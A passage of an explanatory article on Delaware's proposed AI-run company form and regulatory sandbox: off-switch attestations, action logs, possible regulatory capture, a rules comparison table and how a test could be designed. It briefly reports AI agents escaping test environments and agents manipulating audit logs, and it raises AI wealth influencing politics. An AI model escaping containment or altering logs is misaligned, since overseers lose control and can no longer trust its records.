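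Recent incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments have made some legislators more cautious. Callahan replied that those environments were technical sandboxes, meant to contain software, whereas Delaware's sandbox would be a set of rules. "The difference is like a firewall and a fire code," he told WHYY. The distinction is correct, but a fire code relies on inspectors who test the alarms, while an applicant in Delaware would only have to swear that the off-switch works. Norm Ai executives acknowledged in a background paper that AI agents' behaviour "may not be fully predictable" in all situations.

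It is also uncertain whether other states would respect the shield. The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's blog, asks whether a court in another state would defer to Delaware law after an AIC had injured a resident of that state. It also asks whether the activity log might be used as evidence to defeat the shield. For example, if the log showed that the member had read about three near-accidents and done nothing, a victim could use it to argue that the member was personally at fault. That use would serve the purpose for which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want the log.

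### Who is writing the rules

Patibanda-Sanchez would run the sandbox. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework for companies that want to take part, and The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Norm Ai also sells AI compliance software. If a state requires AI-run companies to keep detailed records, some will presumably want to buy such software.

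Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm Ai's legal entity $10,000 for consulting in September. Nay isn't on the subcommittee, and Griffith says its work is separate from the Secretary's. But two subcommittee members, Callahan and Allan Kyle, are partners in an AI consulting business.

On October 26, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer with concerns that the plan could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also warned of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use a state's AI rules to keep competitors out. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he asked Meyer to send documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by November 9.

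Meyer complained that the letter had come just before an election, and said he would wait a few days for "the political winds" to die down. Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Comer will therefore lose the chair in January, around the time Delaware's legislators return. His successor could drop the inquiry, although Lau and colleagues describe Democrats as eager to investigate technology companies. Burns, also a critic of the plan, fears that Congress could go further and take over corporate law, ruining Delaware's business of chartering companies.

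A payment of $10,000 is weak evidence of capture. It is more concerning that Norm Ai has a chance to shape rules its future customers must follow, and that the Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements the two had.

Delaware also has a financial interest in the proposal. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". LoPucki predicted that this motive would keep states from restraining AI-run companies. That effect would probably be slow, because each AIC would pay only $1,000 a year. If there were 10,000 of them, they would raise $10 million, about 0.5% of what Delaware collects from companies now. The state may care more about keeping its lead over Texas and Nevada, which have been winning companies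 away from it.

### What would remain without the sandbox

One of the bill's two main chapters creates the AIC, and the other creates the sandbox. The whole Act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless legislators extend it. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that if the test went well, she wanted to move the AIC "out of the sandbox" and into the state's ordinary law. The last column of the table covers the case where legislators then keep the AIC chapter as drafted and let the sandbox chapter lapse.

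| Matter | Ordinary Delaware LLC | AIC in the sandbox | AIC after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A filing | A filing and the committee's approval | A filing |
| Owner | Not named in the founding document; Bayern thinks there need be none | One, named in a public filing | The same |
| Minimum capital | None | Set by the Secretary of State | The same |
| The AI's knowledge and intent | No special rule | Presumed | The same |
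| Record of the AI's actions | Not required | Required; officials can inspect it on request | Required, but without that right to inspect |
| Proven or sworn ability to stop the AI | Not required | Sworn | Not required |
| Customers | Anyone | Entities only | Anyone |
| Time limit | None | 24 months for each test | None |

An AI that already ran an LLC with an owner would gain little power if the company became an AIC, because the owner would keep the same control. The AIC resembles the A-corp, but Delaware's draft doesn't include a system of digital keys to show what an AI may sign. Idaho's and Utah's bans on AI personhood wouldn't obviously affect the AIC.

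The company chapter adds some real restraints to LLC law, especially minimum capital, a permanent owner and the presumptions about knowledge. A public filing that names the member is less useful than it sounds, because the member can be an LLC whose founding document doesn't name its owner.

But many of the protections that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe apply only in the sandbox, including admission by a committee, warnings to customers and rapid suspension. After the sandbox, the Attorney General, the Secretary of State or a creditor could still ask a court to dissolve an AIC for cause, but nobody would have screened the AIC first, and it could sell to the public. Legislators could also apply the sandbox's rules to ordinary LLCs run by an AI, since a warning or a working off-switch doesn't depend on the company's legal form.

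### What a test could find out

A well-run test could show officials whether AICs pay their debts, how often customers complain, and whether the minimum capital covers the claims against them. Officials would need to compare the AI's log with the company's bank statements, because an agent might alter the evidence they use to judge it. Fasken notes reports of agents that manipulated audit logs.

The records could also show who really controls the business, because the AI and the member must each document their actions. If an AI took 50,000 recorded actions in two years and its member took none, the member would be an owner in name only, with every decision left to the software. If members often stopped trades or changed the agent's instructions, that would be good evidence that ownership still restrained the AI. Either result would be more informative about de facto control than the published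 experiments with shops and vending machines.

To measure what the AIC itself changes, officials would need a comparison group. For example, they could take 40 suitable applicants, choose 20 at random to form AICs, and have the other 20 run similar agents through ordinary LLCs. If both groups had the same reporting rules and exemptions, differences in their debts, complaints or borrowing costs would probably be due to the legal form. The draft doesn't provide for such a comparison. The companies in the sandbox would also probably be more careful than those that formed AICs later, because they would be volunteers chosen by a committee.

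A small test would reveal little about rare, serious accidents. If 20 AICs each ran for two years without one, the true risk could still be as high as about 7% per company per year, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 companies would later have about 700 serious accidents a year.

The test would reveal even less about AI wealth. A business that started with $40,000 and earned 20% a year would have $57,600 after two years, and its owner could withdraw much of that. The test would not show whether owners would go decades without withdrawing money from a much larger fortune, or how an AI would behave if it had enough money to influence politics.

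The sandbox could provide evidence on whether registration and capital rules make AI-run companies easier to restrain. But every AIC is supposed to have an owner, so unless someone exploited the gap in the rule about members, the sandbox couldn't test Bayern's claim that an AI can keep a company after the owner leaves, or whether Hoel and Aguirre are right to fear an AI that nobody owns.

Outsiders might not see much of the evidence. The draft exempts participants' records from Delaware's public-records law, and committee members, including the four nonvoting legislators, must keep them confidential. The committee may publish interim reports but doesn't have to. Its final report is due within six months after the last test ends. If officials took the full six months allowed to start the sandbox, it would close just as the Act expired, and legislators might have to decide whether to extend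 the Act before reading the report.
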